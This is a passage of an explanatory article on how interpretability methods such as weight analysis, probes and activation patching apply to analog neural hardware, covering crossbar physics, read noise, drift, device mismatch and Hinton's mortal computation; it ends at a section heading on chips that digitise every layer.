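# Interpretability of analog and device-specific neural computation

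## Analog neural hardware and the access that interpretability methods need

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training on examples. Nobody decides in advance what a given weight is for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) adopt that definition in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, and warn that an explanation can satisfy its reader but misdescribe the mechanism, and that such an explanation does not make the model safer.

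Nearly all interpretability work is done on digital computers. There, a researcher can read every weight exactly, record every intermediate value, and rerun an input and get the same answer, apart from rounding differences. She can also change one number in the middle of a run and see what follows. Analog hardware represents numbers by continuous physical quantities such as voltage, current or light intensity, and it provides none of these abilities automatically. A weight on an analog chip is a property of a piece of material, so a researcher has to measure it, with some error, and no two runs of the chip agree exactly. Which interpretability methods still work on analog hardware depends on what access each one needs and on how the network was put on the chip.

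### How a crossbar multiplies

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying a vector (list) of signals by a matrix (grid) of weights. Analog hardware usually does this with a crossbar, in which horizontal wires (rows) cross vertical wires (columns), with a small resistive element at every crossing. Each element stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily it passes current. The signals arrive as voltages on the rows.

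Two laws of circuit theory then do the multiplication. By Ohm's law, the current through an element equals its conductance times the voltage across it, which gives a product. By Kirchhoff's current law, all the current that enters a column wire must leave at its end, which gives a sum. Write G_ij for the conductance where row i crosses column j, and v_i for the voltage on row i. The current out of column j is

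I_j = Σ_i G_ij · v_i

and that is one entry of the matrix-vector product. As the derivation in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) makes explicit, an ideal crossbar delivers the whole product in constant time however large the grid, at the price of one device per weight.

For example, an array with two rows and two columns might have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens (µS) along row 1, and 30 and 5 µS along row 2. With 0.2 volts on row 1 and 0.1 volts on row 2, column 1 collects 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5 microamps (µA), and column 2 collects 20 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.5 µA. The array does four multiplications and two additions at once without moving any weights. This is attractive because, as *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains, moving data between memory and processor increasingly limits the speed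 and energy efficiency of ordinary computers.

Real crossbars are messier, and some of the complications make them harder to read. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers commonly store each signed weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. A weight of −10 µS might be stored as 5 µS in the positive device and 15 µS in the negative one, or as 20 µS and 30 µS. In the simplest crossbars, current also leaks through neighbouring cells along sneak paths, which corrupts the reading of any single cell. A transistor at each crossing prevents this. Converters around the grid turn digital numbers into voltages and currents back into digital numbers, which adds rounding errors.

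### Read noise, drift and device mismatch

A conductance can depart from its intended value in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Read noise is random variation between successive measurements of the same quantity. Column 1 should deliver 5 µA, but it delivers 5.03 µA on one reading and 4.96 µA on the next. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the error by the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred readings cut it tenfold. Phase-change memory, a common analog technology that stores a weight in the balance between glassy and crystalline material, typically has 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. Successive readings then share part of their error, so averaging reduces it by less than the square root of the number of readings.

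Drift is slow change in the stored value. A phase-change device loses conductance steadily after programming, and engineers usually describe the loss by a power law, G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν), where ν is the drift coefficient. For ν = 0.01, an element that measures 30 µS a minute after programming measures about 27 µS a month later. The 10 µS element in the same column falls to about 9 µS, and column 1 now delivers 4.5 µA instead of 5. Averaging readings from one afternoon does not remove this loss, because all of them contain it. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) separates drift from read noise by fitting a drift curve to conductance over time, subtracting it from each measurement, and taking the standard deviation of the remainder as the read noise. The devices in that paper drift much less than usual. But the drift coefficient varies with the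 stored conductance, so large and small weights can fade at different rates, and a single correction factor will not restore the original matrix. Any reading of such a chip should therefore be stored with the date it was taken.

Device mismatch is a fixed difference between nominally identical parts. If the same cell on two chips is programmed to 30 µS, one may hold 33 µS and the other 28 µS. Measurement can determine each value, but the value on one chip is a poor guide to the value on another. The crossbar simulator *MemIntelli* (2025) models this spread with a lognormal distribution and expresses it as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A coefficient of 0.1 on a 30 µS target means a typical error of 3 µS. The simulator also models cycle-to-cycle variation, in which a device reaches a different conductance each time it is rewritten. In a finished network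 this looks the same as mismatch, because the conductance stays fixed after the last write. *MemIntelli* applies both variations together with the live noise to an ideal matrix. This is reasonable for predicting accuracy, but interpretability work needs to separate the fixed errors from noise that changes between measurements.

### Three ways a network gets onto a chip

With *copied weights*, engineers train the network on a digital computer and then program the resulting numbers into the hardware. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, report that a rough digital model with random noise added during training is often enough, provided the hardware has no strong nonlinearities or defects. Otherwise, the copy can perform badly. The optical device in *Arbitrary control over multimode wave propagation for machine learning* (2024) has 10,000 adjustable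 parameters, and after training purely in simulation it recognised only 60% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set on which guessing scores 10% and simple digital networks get more than 98%. Copied weights are still the easiest case for interpretability, because researchers can study the digital original with every ordinary tool. Their findings are only hypotheses about the chip, however, and the 60% result shows that the chip can behave very differently from the original.

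*Chip-in-the-loop training* runs inputs through the real device during training while a digital computer calculates the weight updates. In a prominent version, physics-aware training, the computer takes gradients from an approximate digital model of the device. The resulting weights compensate for the quirks of one chip. In photonics, *Metadevices that compute* (2026) recommends this approach, building fabrication disorder, noise and drift into the learned model as well as correcting for them after deployment. This is good engineering, but it makes the network harder to interpret. Once training has adapted to a defect, the defect is part of the computation, and someone who reads the surrounding weights as if the device were ideal will misread them.

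*In-place learning* trains the physical device itself, so there is no digital original and there may be no model of the device. Such training can exploit properties that nobody has measured. A famous example is the chip on which Adrian Thompson evolved a tone detector in the 1990s. Ulmann and colleagues describe two more recent and more controlled schemes, equilibrium propagation and coupled learning. In both, a circuit settles once freely and once with its outputs pushed towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference in squared voltage across its own component between the two states.

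Momeni and colleagues draw a separate distinction that applies across these cases. They call a physical network *isomorphic* if it copies a digital network operation by operation, as a crossbar does, and speak of *broken isomorphism* where training shapes whatever transformation the physics performs. A crossbar has a weight matrix to read, but a trained block of glass has adjustable parameters that are not guaranteed to act as weights between identifiable neurons. Surveys also classify training methods in other ways. The middle category in *Beyond Silicon* (2026), for instance, is reservoir computing, in which the material stays untrained and a simple output layer is trained to interpret its response. Everything such a system has learned is in a few weights, which are often digital, and the material that feeds them is the hard part to interpret.

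### Mortal computation

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a 2022 paper from his time at Google Brain, Geoffrey Hinton calls the pure form of in-place learning *mortal computation*. A basic principle of computer science is that software should be separable from hardware, so that the same weights run on any copy of the machine. Hinton calls knowledge in that form immortal because it outlives each device that holds it. He proposes giving up this separation in exchange for large savings in energy and fabrication cost. Manufacturers could then tolerate large and unknown variations in the wiring and response of each device, and a learning procedure would find parameter values that make good use of that particular device. Those values would be useless on any other device, so the computation would die with its hardware.

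In the abstract of a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says the learning algorithm has to use the hardware's analog properties "without having a good model of those properties". Backpropagation, the standard training method, cannot do this because it computes how each weight affects the final error by working backwards through every operation, which requires perfect knowledge of those operations. It cannot work through a black box unless somebody first fits a differentiable model to the box. Another method is to change weights at random and see whether the result improves, but with millions of weights, the effect of any one change is obscured by the effects of the others.

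Hinton's own candidate, the Forward-Forward algorithm, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Each layer learns separately to make the sum of its squared signals high for real data and low for fake data (or the reverse), so training doesn't require sending signals back through hardware whose physics is unknown. The algorithm reached 1.37% error on MNIST, against about 1.4% for comparable networks trained with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its best result with two hidden layers was 41% error, against 37% for backpropagation. These tests show that a learning rule can work without a model of the forward pass. However, Hinton ran them as digital simulations, not on a mortal computer, and he says that scaling to large networks remains to be seen.

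The term has since loosened. Ulmann and colleagues apply it to any analog network whose weights engineers cannot simply copy to another chip, including ones that began as a digital model and then had some fine-tuning on the hardware. A network can be mortal in this wider sense and still be perfectly readable, because anyone with the right instrument can read its weights on the original chip. For interpretability, the worrying part of Hinton's proposal is the learning that relies on properties nobody has characterised. His remedy for mortality is distillation, in which a new device learns to match the old one's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. He suggests this on the grounds that what we really care about is the function from input to output. Distillation does not help interpreters much, because they also care about the mechanism, and two devices can compute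 the same function by different mechanisms.

As of 2026, analog neural hardware is still small. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest programmable crossbars hold about a million parameters in one array and fewer than 100 million on a chip, while the largest language models have around a trillion, at least ten thousand times as many. The paper proposes fixed analog devices that would run a trillion-parameter model directly in the physics of glass or semiconductor, but these exist only as back-of-the-envelope calculations. The startup Taalas has hard-wired an 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1, into a chip, but that chip is digital. Ulmann and colleagues list the obstacles to analog memory as variation between devices, drift, noise, limited endurance under rewriting, and the overhead of converting signals to digital form. For now,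 interpretability methods can be tried on analog chips only with small networks.

### The methods and the access they need

Judging by the inventory in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the standard interpretability toolkit contains probes, methods that patch internal signals, and automated searches for circuits, the sub-networks that carry out particular tasks. Gradient attribution also belongs in this toolkit.

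**Weight analysis** is the search for structure in a network's stored weights without running the network. Examples of such structure are a unit whose incoming weights form an edge detector, or a pair of layers whose weight matrices have a product with a simple form.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that learns to read a given piece of information from a network's internal signals. If a probe can tell from the middle layer whether a sentence is in the past tense, then that layer carries the information, though the network may not use it.

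A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that learns to rewrite internal signals as a few active, hopefully meaningful, features. It addresses a problem that Seet and colleagues call superposition. A network often represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts, and examining neurons one by one is misleading.

**Ablation** switches off a component, or fixes it at a constant value, to see what the network loses. Engineers call this clamping when they do it to a circuit.

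**Activation patching** replaces an internal signal in one run with its value from another run. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to another. If copying a single signal from the second run into the first changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that signal carries the information that made the answers differ.

**Gradient attribution** computes how much the output would change for a tiny change in an input or internal signal, with the same backward calculation used to train the network.

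The table lists what each method needs to access inside the network and whether an average over repeated measurements is enough. The entries follow from how the methods work, not from trials on chips.

| Method | Read weights | Record signals | Repeat a run | Alter a run | Compute gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Yes; on average, unless the claim turns on small differences between weights | No | No | No | No |
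| Probe | No | Yes, on average | No | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes, many at once; on average, with noise limiting how well it can rebuild them | No | No | No |
| Ablation | No | Output only | On average | Yes; the component must go off or hold steady | No |
| Activation patching | No | Yes, at the place of the patch | On average for claims about many runs, exactly for a claim about one | Yes; error must be small beside the difference under test | No |
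| Gradient attribution | Yes, or a model of the device | Yes | No | No | Yes; an approximation may do |

Probes and sparse autoencoders learn by gradient descent, but their gradients run only through the probe or autoencoder, which can sit on an ordinary computer beside the chip. They need only recorded signals from the chip, and whether these are available depends on its design. Many analog accelerators convert signals to digital form between layers, so the recordings already exist. The conversion can use more energy and chip area than the analog computation it serves, a problem engineers call the ADC (analog-to-digital converter) wall. Ulmann and colleagues describe the ideal accelerator as one that keeps everything analog until the final output. Such a chip would save the conversion energy, but a probe would have no internal signals to read unless the designers added test contacts.

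Exact repetition matters most for patching, in which a researcher reruns a network on the same input with one internal value changed. On a digital machine, any difference in the output must come from that change. On an analog chip, noise would make the two runs differ anyway, so the researcher has to compare many altered runs with many unaltered ones, and finish before drift moves the baseline. Device mismatch does not disturb the comparison, since both sets of runs use the same chip, but it limits how far the result applies to other chips. Seet and colleagues point to a formal account in which an explanation of a network counts as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of such changes. Without some form of patching, an explanation of an analog network could not be tested against that standard.

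Where a device's physics is unknown, neither backpropagation nor gradient-based attribution can be applied to it directly, so both need a model of the device. Momeni and colleagues note that chip-in-the-loop training can work with a gradient that points only roughly in the right direction. The same tolerance does not extend to attribution maps. In training, the next forward pass on the real chip exposes a bad step and later updates can repair it, but an attribution map is the final product, so no later step corrects its errors.

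### Who has raised the question

Few people have studied how to interpret analog neural hardware. Rager and Webster considered an extreme case, nanowire networks, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose notes cite web pages consulted as late as December 2022. Fabricators make these networks by letting a drop of liquid full of tiny wires settle on an insulating surface. The wires land at random, so every device has its own layout and there is no design drawing to compare it with. Rager and Webster wrote that they were "not aware of" active research on the interpretability of AI at the hardware level, though they do not describe a systematic search. They also noted that a 97-page review of brain-inspired computing had only one paragraph on misaligned AI. They expected an external digital computer to train nanowire networks and thought that this computer might help researchers understand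 the wires. That hope depends on in-place learning, in Hinton's sense, staying rare.

Hinton's idea prompted a similar worry soon afterwards. *Hinton*, a short LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023), paraphrases him as predicting chunks of trained matter that are "otherwise inscrutable" and rely on the defects of their particular hardware. The post doubts part of this and suggests that scanning equipment like that used to examine processors, together with a learned converter, could copy knowledge out of a chip more precisely than distillation alone. That is a guess about future instruments, but the disagreement is over whether a device's quirks are unknowable or only unmeasured so far.

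Academic work came later and is mostly conceptual. In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) argue that digital systems are easier to explain at the level of information processing because they have discrete, well-defined states. They add that analog systems might regain some of this explainability if designers build them from separate modules with identifiable functions. Seet and colleagues say that noise makes it harder to identify the precise states behind a behaviour. They give no measurement and cite Kiener and colleagues, with whom they share an author, so the two papers make roughly one argument. The appeal to discrete states also seems weaker to me than it appears.

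## Reading the weights of an analog chip

To analyse the weights of an analog chip, a researcher first has to measure every conductance. The measured value can differ from both the value the engineers meant to store and the value the cell actually holds.

Programming error is the difference between a cell's intended weight and its actual weight. The network computes with the actual weights, so for an interpreter this error is part of the network. A reading is wrong only when the measured weight differs from the actual one. In phase-change memory, this measurement error is usually smaller than the programming error. *Bayes2IMC* (2024) reports that the random error from writing to a device is larger than the read noise. A chip can therefore be a poor copy of its digital original and still be fairly easy to read.

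### Measuring one conductance

To measure a conductance, the chip puts a known voltage across the cell, lets current flow for a fixed time, and turns the collected charge into a number. Dividing the charge by the voltage and the time gives the conductance. The voltage is usually 0.1 or 0.2 volts, which is low enough not to reprogram the cell.

Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, simulate an IBM converter that turns a column's current into a digital count. The current charges a small capacitor. When the capacitor is full, a switch diverts the current to a second one, then back to the first, and a counter records a pulse at each switch. At the full-scale current of 100 µA, the circuit produces about six billion pulses a second, or about 760 in a full-length read of 127 nanoseconds. The engineers sized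 the converter for the combined current of the 512 cells in a column. A single 25 µS cell at 0.2 volts passes only 5 µA and gives about 38 pulses, so one reading cannot distinguish it from a cell that is 2% stronger.

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, faced a similar limit on a fabricated chip, where they set the top of a single device's range at 80 counts. A weight half that size covers 40 counts, and rounding to a whole count can change its value by just over 1%. A little noise helps if it moves the count up or down by a pulse between readings, because the average of many readings then settles between whole counts.

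Neighbouring cells can cause larger read errors than the converter. In the earlier two-by-two array, row 1 held 10 and 20 µS and row 2 held 30 and 5 µS. To read the 10 µS cell, a researcher puts 0.2 volts on row 1, grounds column 1, and leaves the other two wires unconnected. The target cell carries 2 µA, but current also flows through the 20 µS cell to column 2, through the 5 µS cell to row 2, and through the 30 µS cell into column 1. These three conductances in series are equivalent to 3.5 µS, so she measures 13.5 µS, an error of 35%. If she also grounds row 2 and column 2, the stray current flows to ground through column 2 and she measures 10 µS. The design in *2T1R Regulated Memristor Conductance Control Array Architecture for Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) uses this remedy, grounding both ends of every unselected cell.

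The transistor that selects a cell also takes a small share of the voltage, so the cell appears weaker than it is. Luquin and colleagues call this weaker value the apparent weight and predict it with a quadratic function of the cell's conductance. The error is the same on every reading, so researchers can correct for it once they have characterised the transistor.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors it leaves

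Some noise, such as that from the thermal motion of electrons, does not depend on its earlier values. The formula in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* gives a thermal noise of about 5 nanoamps for a 30 µS cell at room temperature with a read bandwidth of 50 MHz. The signal is 6 µA, so the error is less than 0.1%. The same paper calculates that a cell could hold about 930 distinguishable levels if thermal noise were the only limit.

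Averaging N readings divides this sort of noise by √N. Suppose each reading also contains a slower error that is the same in all N readings. If the two errors have standard deviations σ_fast and σ_slow, the error of the average is

√(σ_fast² / N + σ_slow²)

With 1% fast noise and 0.3% slow error, a single reading is off by about 1.04%, the average of 100 readings by 0.32%, and the average of 10,000 by 0.30%. Going from 100 readings to 10,000 therefore reduces the error by only about 0.02 percentage points.

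Real memory cells have a lot of slow error. Luquin and colleagues measured phase-change devices at 0.2 volts and found that 1/f noise dominated. Larger conductances had more noise in absolute terms but less relative to their size. If designers store a weight as the difference between two devices, a small weight held as 30 µS minus 28 µS has the noise of two large conductances. Le Gallo and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the devices of the opposite sign close to zero.

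Memristors are memory cells whose conductance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. In *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors monolithically integrated on CMOS* (*Nature*, 2023), Rao, Tang and colleagues traced most of the read fluctuation in their memristors to random telegraph noise, in which the current jumps at random moments between two or more fixed levels. According to them, programming leaves incomplete side channels next to the main conducting path, and a nearby defect can trap an electron and block a side channel until the electron escapes. If a researcher takes all her readings while an electron is trapped, her average will be precise but will describe only one of the levels.

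Raising the read voltage would reduce the effect of thermal noise, because the same current noise then corresponds to a smaller error in conductance. But the voltage also affects the cell, and in the tantalum-oxide memristors studied in *Benchmarking stochasticity behind reproducibility* (2024), the noise became larger and less steady at around 0.4 volts. Devices set to the same conductance also differed in how noisy they were, so a single error bar is not enough for a whole array.

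Drift is manageable for a researcher who only wants a snapshot of the weights. The better of the two device designs in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* has a median drift coefficient of 0.006. Under the usual power law, a device with that coefficient loses 2.4% of its conductance during a measurement that runs from one minute to one hour after programming. On a month-old chip, it loses less than 0.001% during a measurement of the same length, because drift slows as the device ages. Given a choice, an old chip is therefore the better one to read. The drift that has already happened is, like programming error, part of the network being read.

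Temperature needs more care, because a difference of a few degrees between two sessions could easily change the readings by more than the read noise does. The same IBM team fitted the conductance of devices in their least conductive state to an exponential law with an activation energy, a measure of how strongly heat helps current flow. The activation energy was 0.29 electronvolts for the phase-change material alone and about 0.10 for the finished device, in which a thin conducting film carries much of the current. By that law, warming the chip from 25 to 35 °C raises the conductance of the finished device by about 13%, compared with about 44% for the bare material.

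### Precision on real arrays

Engineers usually state precision in bits, where n bits means 2ⁿ distinguishable levels. The IBM team puts the typical effective precision of analog matrix multiplication at 3 to 4 bits, or 8 to 16 levels, and reports more than 5 bits on its own array of 10 by 8 devices. In its tests of single columns, cells in favourable states exceeded 6 bits, while those close to the most conductive state were less precise. These figures include programming error as well as read noise, so they understate how precisely a careful researcher could read the array afterwards.

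Programming a cell requires reading it, because engineers measure the cell, adjust it with a pulse, and measure again until the value is close enough. *Efficient combinatorial optimization by quantum-inspired parallel annealing in analogue memristor crossbar* describes reading each cell at 0.2 volts and stopping when its conductance was within 5 µS of the target, a tolerance of about one-thirtieth of the roughly 150 µS range.

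Rao and colleagues set a single memristor to 2,048 levels between 50 and 4,144 µS, in steps of 2 µS. Earlier work had reached no more than about 200 levels. Rao's team first applied small voltage pulses that removed or completed the unstable side channels, which suppressed most of the telegraph noise. Every reading at 0.2 volts then fell within 1 µS of its target, and three neighbouring levels stayed distinct over 1,000 seconds of continuous reading.

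The team obtained the 2,048 levels using high-resolution equipment outside the chip. When they programmed a full 256 by 256 array with the chip's own circuits, they got 64 levels, because the on-chip converters had only 6 bits. Anyone who reads a finished chip through its own converters will face the same limit on each reading. The denoising pulses work by changing the conducting channels, so if a network has learned in place on noisy cells, denoising them before measurement alters the network under study. The change may be slight, but this can't be assumed.

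Several imprecise devices can together store one number more precisely. *Programming memristor arrays with arbitrarily high precision for analog computing* represents each number as a weighted sum of devices, in which each later device compensates for the programming error of the earlier ones. J. Joshua Yang, the corresponding author of the 2,048-level work, led the team, according to USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024). Suppose the target is 37.3 µS and the first device lands on 36.8. A second device that counts for one tenth aims at 5 µS to supply the missing 0.5, and lands on 4.8. The total is now 37.28, and a third device that counts for one hundredth can make up most of the rest. To recover the weight, a researcher has to read all the devices and know how much each one counts. The corrections also assume that the earlier devices'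 conductances don't change. If the first one drifts by 1%, the total moves by nearly 0.4 µS, far more than the 0.02 µS error left for the third device to correct.

Some papers claim even higher precision. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) models read noise across 3,000 molecular devices with conductances from 200 nanosiemens to 5.9 millisiemens. Fourteen bits would mean 16,384 levels, about 0.36 microsiemens apart. The noise model adds a random Gaussian error to the conductance, and the size of the error depends on the stored level. The paper names 1/f noise, which is correlated over time, as one of the two noise sources. But the model draws each error independently, so it can't be used to estimate how much error would remain after averaging repeated reads.

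A researcher can also recover the whole matrix without touching single cells. Le Gallo and colleagues programmed a random matrix W into each of their 64 cores, sent in 2,048 random input vectors, and looked for the matrix Ŵ that best explained the measured outputs by least squares. Each output depends on 256 weights, so there were eight equations for every unknown. They could then split the total error into two parts:

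y_measured − Wx = (Ŵx − Wx) + (y_measured − Ŵx)

The first part is the difference between the intended matrix and the one the chip seems to apply. The second is what no fixed matrix can explain, such as noise and nonlinear behaviour. The second part is especially useful for interpretability because it measures how well any fixed weight matrix can describe the chip.

The wires along a column have resistance, so current from active cells lowers the voltage that other cells receive. This effect, called IR-drop, depends on which inputs are on and on the cells' conductances. Luquin and colleagues simulated a column of 512 cells and found that circuit imperfections, mostly IR-drop, produced an output error whose spread was 2.5% of that of the correct outputs. Read noise added an error of about the same size. A cell therefore has one effective weight when a researcher reads it alone and slightly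 different ones when its neighbours are active. Fitting the weights by least squares on realistic inputs gives an average of the values they take in use, and this is probably the better matrix to interpret.

### How much error can weight analysis tolerate?

Any weight matrix is a sum of components, each of which pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs. A component's strength is its singular value. Researchers often look at the strongest components, since they show what a layer mainly responds to and what it does in response.

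Suppose a researcher reads each weight in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with an independent random error of standard deviation σ = 0.01. Standard results from random matrix theory then give three numbers.

The largest singular value of the error matrix is about σ(√1000 + √1000) ≈ 0.63. A component of the true matrix shows up in the singular values of the measured matrix only if its own singular value exceeds σ√1000 ≈ 0.32. Above that threshold, the squared cosine between the component's recovered and true directions is 1 − (0.32/s)², where s is its true singular value. The squared cosine is about 0.75 at s = 0.63, an error of 30 degrees, and 0.99 at s = 3.2.

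A component with singular value 0.32, spread evenly over a million weights, contributes only about 0.0003 to each one. That is about a thirtieth of the error on a single weight, but the component becomes detectable at about this strength because its pattern repeats across the whole grid. This repetition doesn't help when measuring one small weight, so a weight measured as 0.01 could easily be zero.

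The analysis so far assumes that errors are independent, but on a real chip they probably are not. Suppose the converter at the foot of each column has a small uncorrected offset, again with a standard deviation of 0.01, which shifts all 1,000 weights in the column together. The error on any one weight is the same size as before, but the offsets together form a single component with a singular value of about 10, sixteen times the largest that independent errors produce. A researcher who ranked the components by strength might well find this one at the top and try to interpret it. Averaging repeated reads would not remove it, since the offset is the same every time. Swapping the converters, if the design allows it, or reading cells with known values would expose it.

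### Transformers on simulated analog chips

Programming error and noise also determine how far the network on the chip resembles the original. Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Attention Under Attack*, studied this with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, using IBM's open-source simulator of analog hardware. They modelled each multiplication as

y = Q_ADC((W + ΔW) · Q_DAC(x) + ε)

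Here ΔW is the error in the stored weights, ε is noise at the output, and the two Qs are the rounding in the input and output converters. In the main setting, the random weight error had a standard deviation of 5% of the largest conductance. The simulator also added read noise, output noise and drift, and applied a global correction for the drift. Rahman and Qian did not retrain the models to tolerate these errors.

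Scores fell after the switch to simulated analog hardware, mostly by one to three points. The table gives the percentages before and after. The first two tasks use accuracy, and question answering uses F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Movie-review sentiment | Logical inference between sentences | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | not tested | 80 → 79 | not tested |
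| BERT | 93 → 92 | 84 → 83 | 89 → 88 |
| ALBERT | 93 → 90 | not tested | not tested |
| RoBERTa | 94 → 92 | 87 → 85 | 95 → 89 |
| DeBERTa | not tested | 91 → 89 | 95 → 92 |

Two small generative models, Phi-3-mini and LLaMA-3.2-1B, each lost 2.6 points on a set of school science questions. When the noise doubled, they lost 7.1 and 6.4 points, respectively.

Small drops in score can accompany larger changes inside a model. DeBERTa lost only two points on the inference task, but its loss, which penalises confident mistakes, nearly tripled from 0.48 to 1.40. Rahman and Qian also added noise to one type of matrix at a time. Performance fell most when the noise was in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, which determine how much each word attends to the others and what it takes from them. Noise in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, did less damage. They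 then compared each of RoBERTa's attention heads, the units that distribute attention over the words, with its digital counterpart on question answering. The differences grew with depth, and most of the heads that changed spread their attention more widely.

Rahman and Qian conclude that higher-level reasoning is more sensitive to analog noise. But each layer in a noisy network also receives the errors of every layer before it, and this alone would be expected to make errors grow with depth. Rahman and Qian's list of error sources also leaves out IR-drop, the largest circuit effect that Luquin and colleagues found. When Luquin's team simulated BERT and ALBERT with increasing wire resistance, accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, even though they had trained the models to tolerate random noise. An explanation of what an attention head does in the digital original therefore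 needs to be checked again on the chip, especially in the later layers.

### Comparison with rounded digital models

Digital models also run with imprecise weights, because engineers routinely round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. If the largest weight is 1 and one scale covers the whole matrix, 8-bit rounding leaves a typical error of about 0.002 and 4-bit rounding about 0.04. The 0.05 in Rahman and Qian's simulation is a little larger than the 4-bit error and more than twenty times the 8-bit error. Many rounding schemes use a separate scale for each small group of weights, so their errors are smaller in practice.

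A rounded model is a new network whose weights, unlike those of an analog chip, are known exactly. A circuit found in the original may be missing from the rounded copy, but a researcher can check by repeating the whole analysis on the copy. Rahman and Qian point out that rounding error stays fixed while the model runs, whereas some analog errors change over time and affect many computations together. Programming error on a chip also stays fixed, so a researcher can treat the programmed chip as a new network too, as long as she accepts the reading error.

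This also weakens the argument that digital systems are easier to explain because they have discrete states. A 4-bit digital weight has 16 possible values, and Rao and colleagues' memristor had 2,048. A digital machine does guarantee that two people who read the same weight get the same value, but this matters less if the analysis can tolerate a 1% disagreement.

### Interference weights

A network can be hard to interpret even when its weights are known exactly. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly, researchers at Anthropic, attribute much of this difficulty to interference weights. These are connections between features that do nothing useful, and they arise because the connections have to share limited space under superposition. The researchers trained a toy model, in which 100 features pass through 20 dimensions, twice from different random starting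 points. The useful weights agreed between the two runs, but the interference weights did not. They describe the note as very preliminary, but suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights.

The follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer language model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. It calculated the model's virtual weights, about 331 million direct connections between tokens (pieces of words), features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" pushed the model towards continuing with "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight had any effect, it made the predictions worse. A researcher who read only the weights would have listed it as the main thing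 the model had learned about "IN".

A weight's size was generally a poor guide to its usefulness, although in some cases, such as a feature for Chinese text, the largest weights were also the useful ones. Turner and colleagues got further by estimating how much each weight affected the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss, which was about 3.3 nats (a unit of information), by only about 0.01 nats. Removing the same share of weights by size raised the loss far more. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample still helped on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model.

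Read noise hides small weights, including some that matter, but overlap between unrelated features is often a larger problem. For example, two features might each be a direction of length 1 in 256 dimensions, the width of Turner and colleagues' model, with a typical entry of about 0.06. If a researcher measures every entry with an independent error of 0.01, the error in the virtual weight between the two features is about 0.014. Two random, unrelated directions in 256 dimensions already overlap by about 0.06, more than four times as much. At this precision, a better instrument would remove only a small part of the confusion between useful and useless weights. To tell them apart, Turner and colleagues removed weights and measured the change in loss on up to a billion tokens. A researcher with measured conductances could do the same in a digital simulation, provided that the simulation behaves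 like the chip.

### Different parameters with the same activity

Neuroscientists have long worked on circuits whose parameters they could measure only roughly. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomach of crustaceans, varying the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity. Physical resistor networks can also reach the same solution to a task with different conductances.

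If many sets of values give the same behaviour, a reading of an analog chip's weights that is 1% off may still describe a network that does the same thing. For the same reason, a table of weights from one device may be a poor guide to another that behaves identically. Small errors may still matter, because many of the simulated circuits did not produce a normal rhythm, and a change that one circuit tolerates may stop another from working.

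A researcher can test whether her measurements of a chip's weights are precise enough to support her explanation of the network. She draws a few hundred sets of weights that fit the measurements, given their error bars, and runs each set on a digital computer. If her explanation holds in nearly all of them, better measurements would add little. If it changes from one draw to the next, she has to measure more precisely or claim less. The draws have to include errors that cells share, such as converter offsets and changes in temperature, because independent errors largely cancel in the sums that a network computes, but shared errors do not.

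## Recording internal signals and training probes on them

Probes and sparse autoencoders need only recordings of a network's internal signals (the activations) and the inputs that produced them, not measured weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) follows the usual procedure for digital models. It runs the model on a set of labelled texts, saves each layer's activations at the last token, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. On an analog chip, recording the activations is the hard part.

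### Chips that digitise every layer

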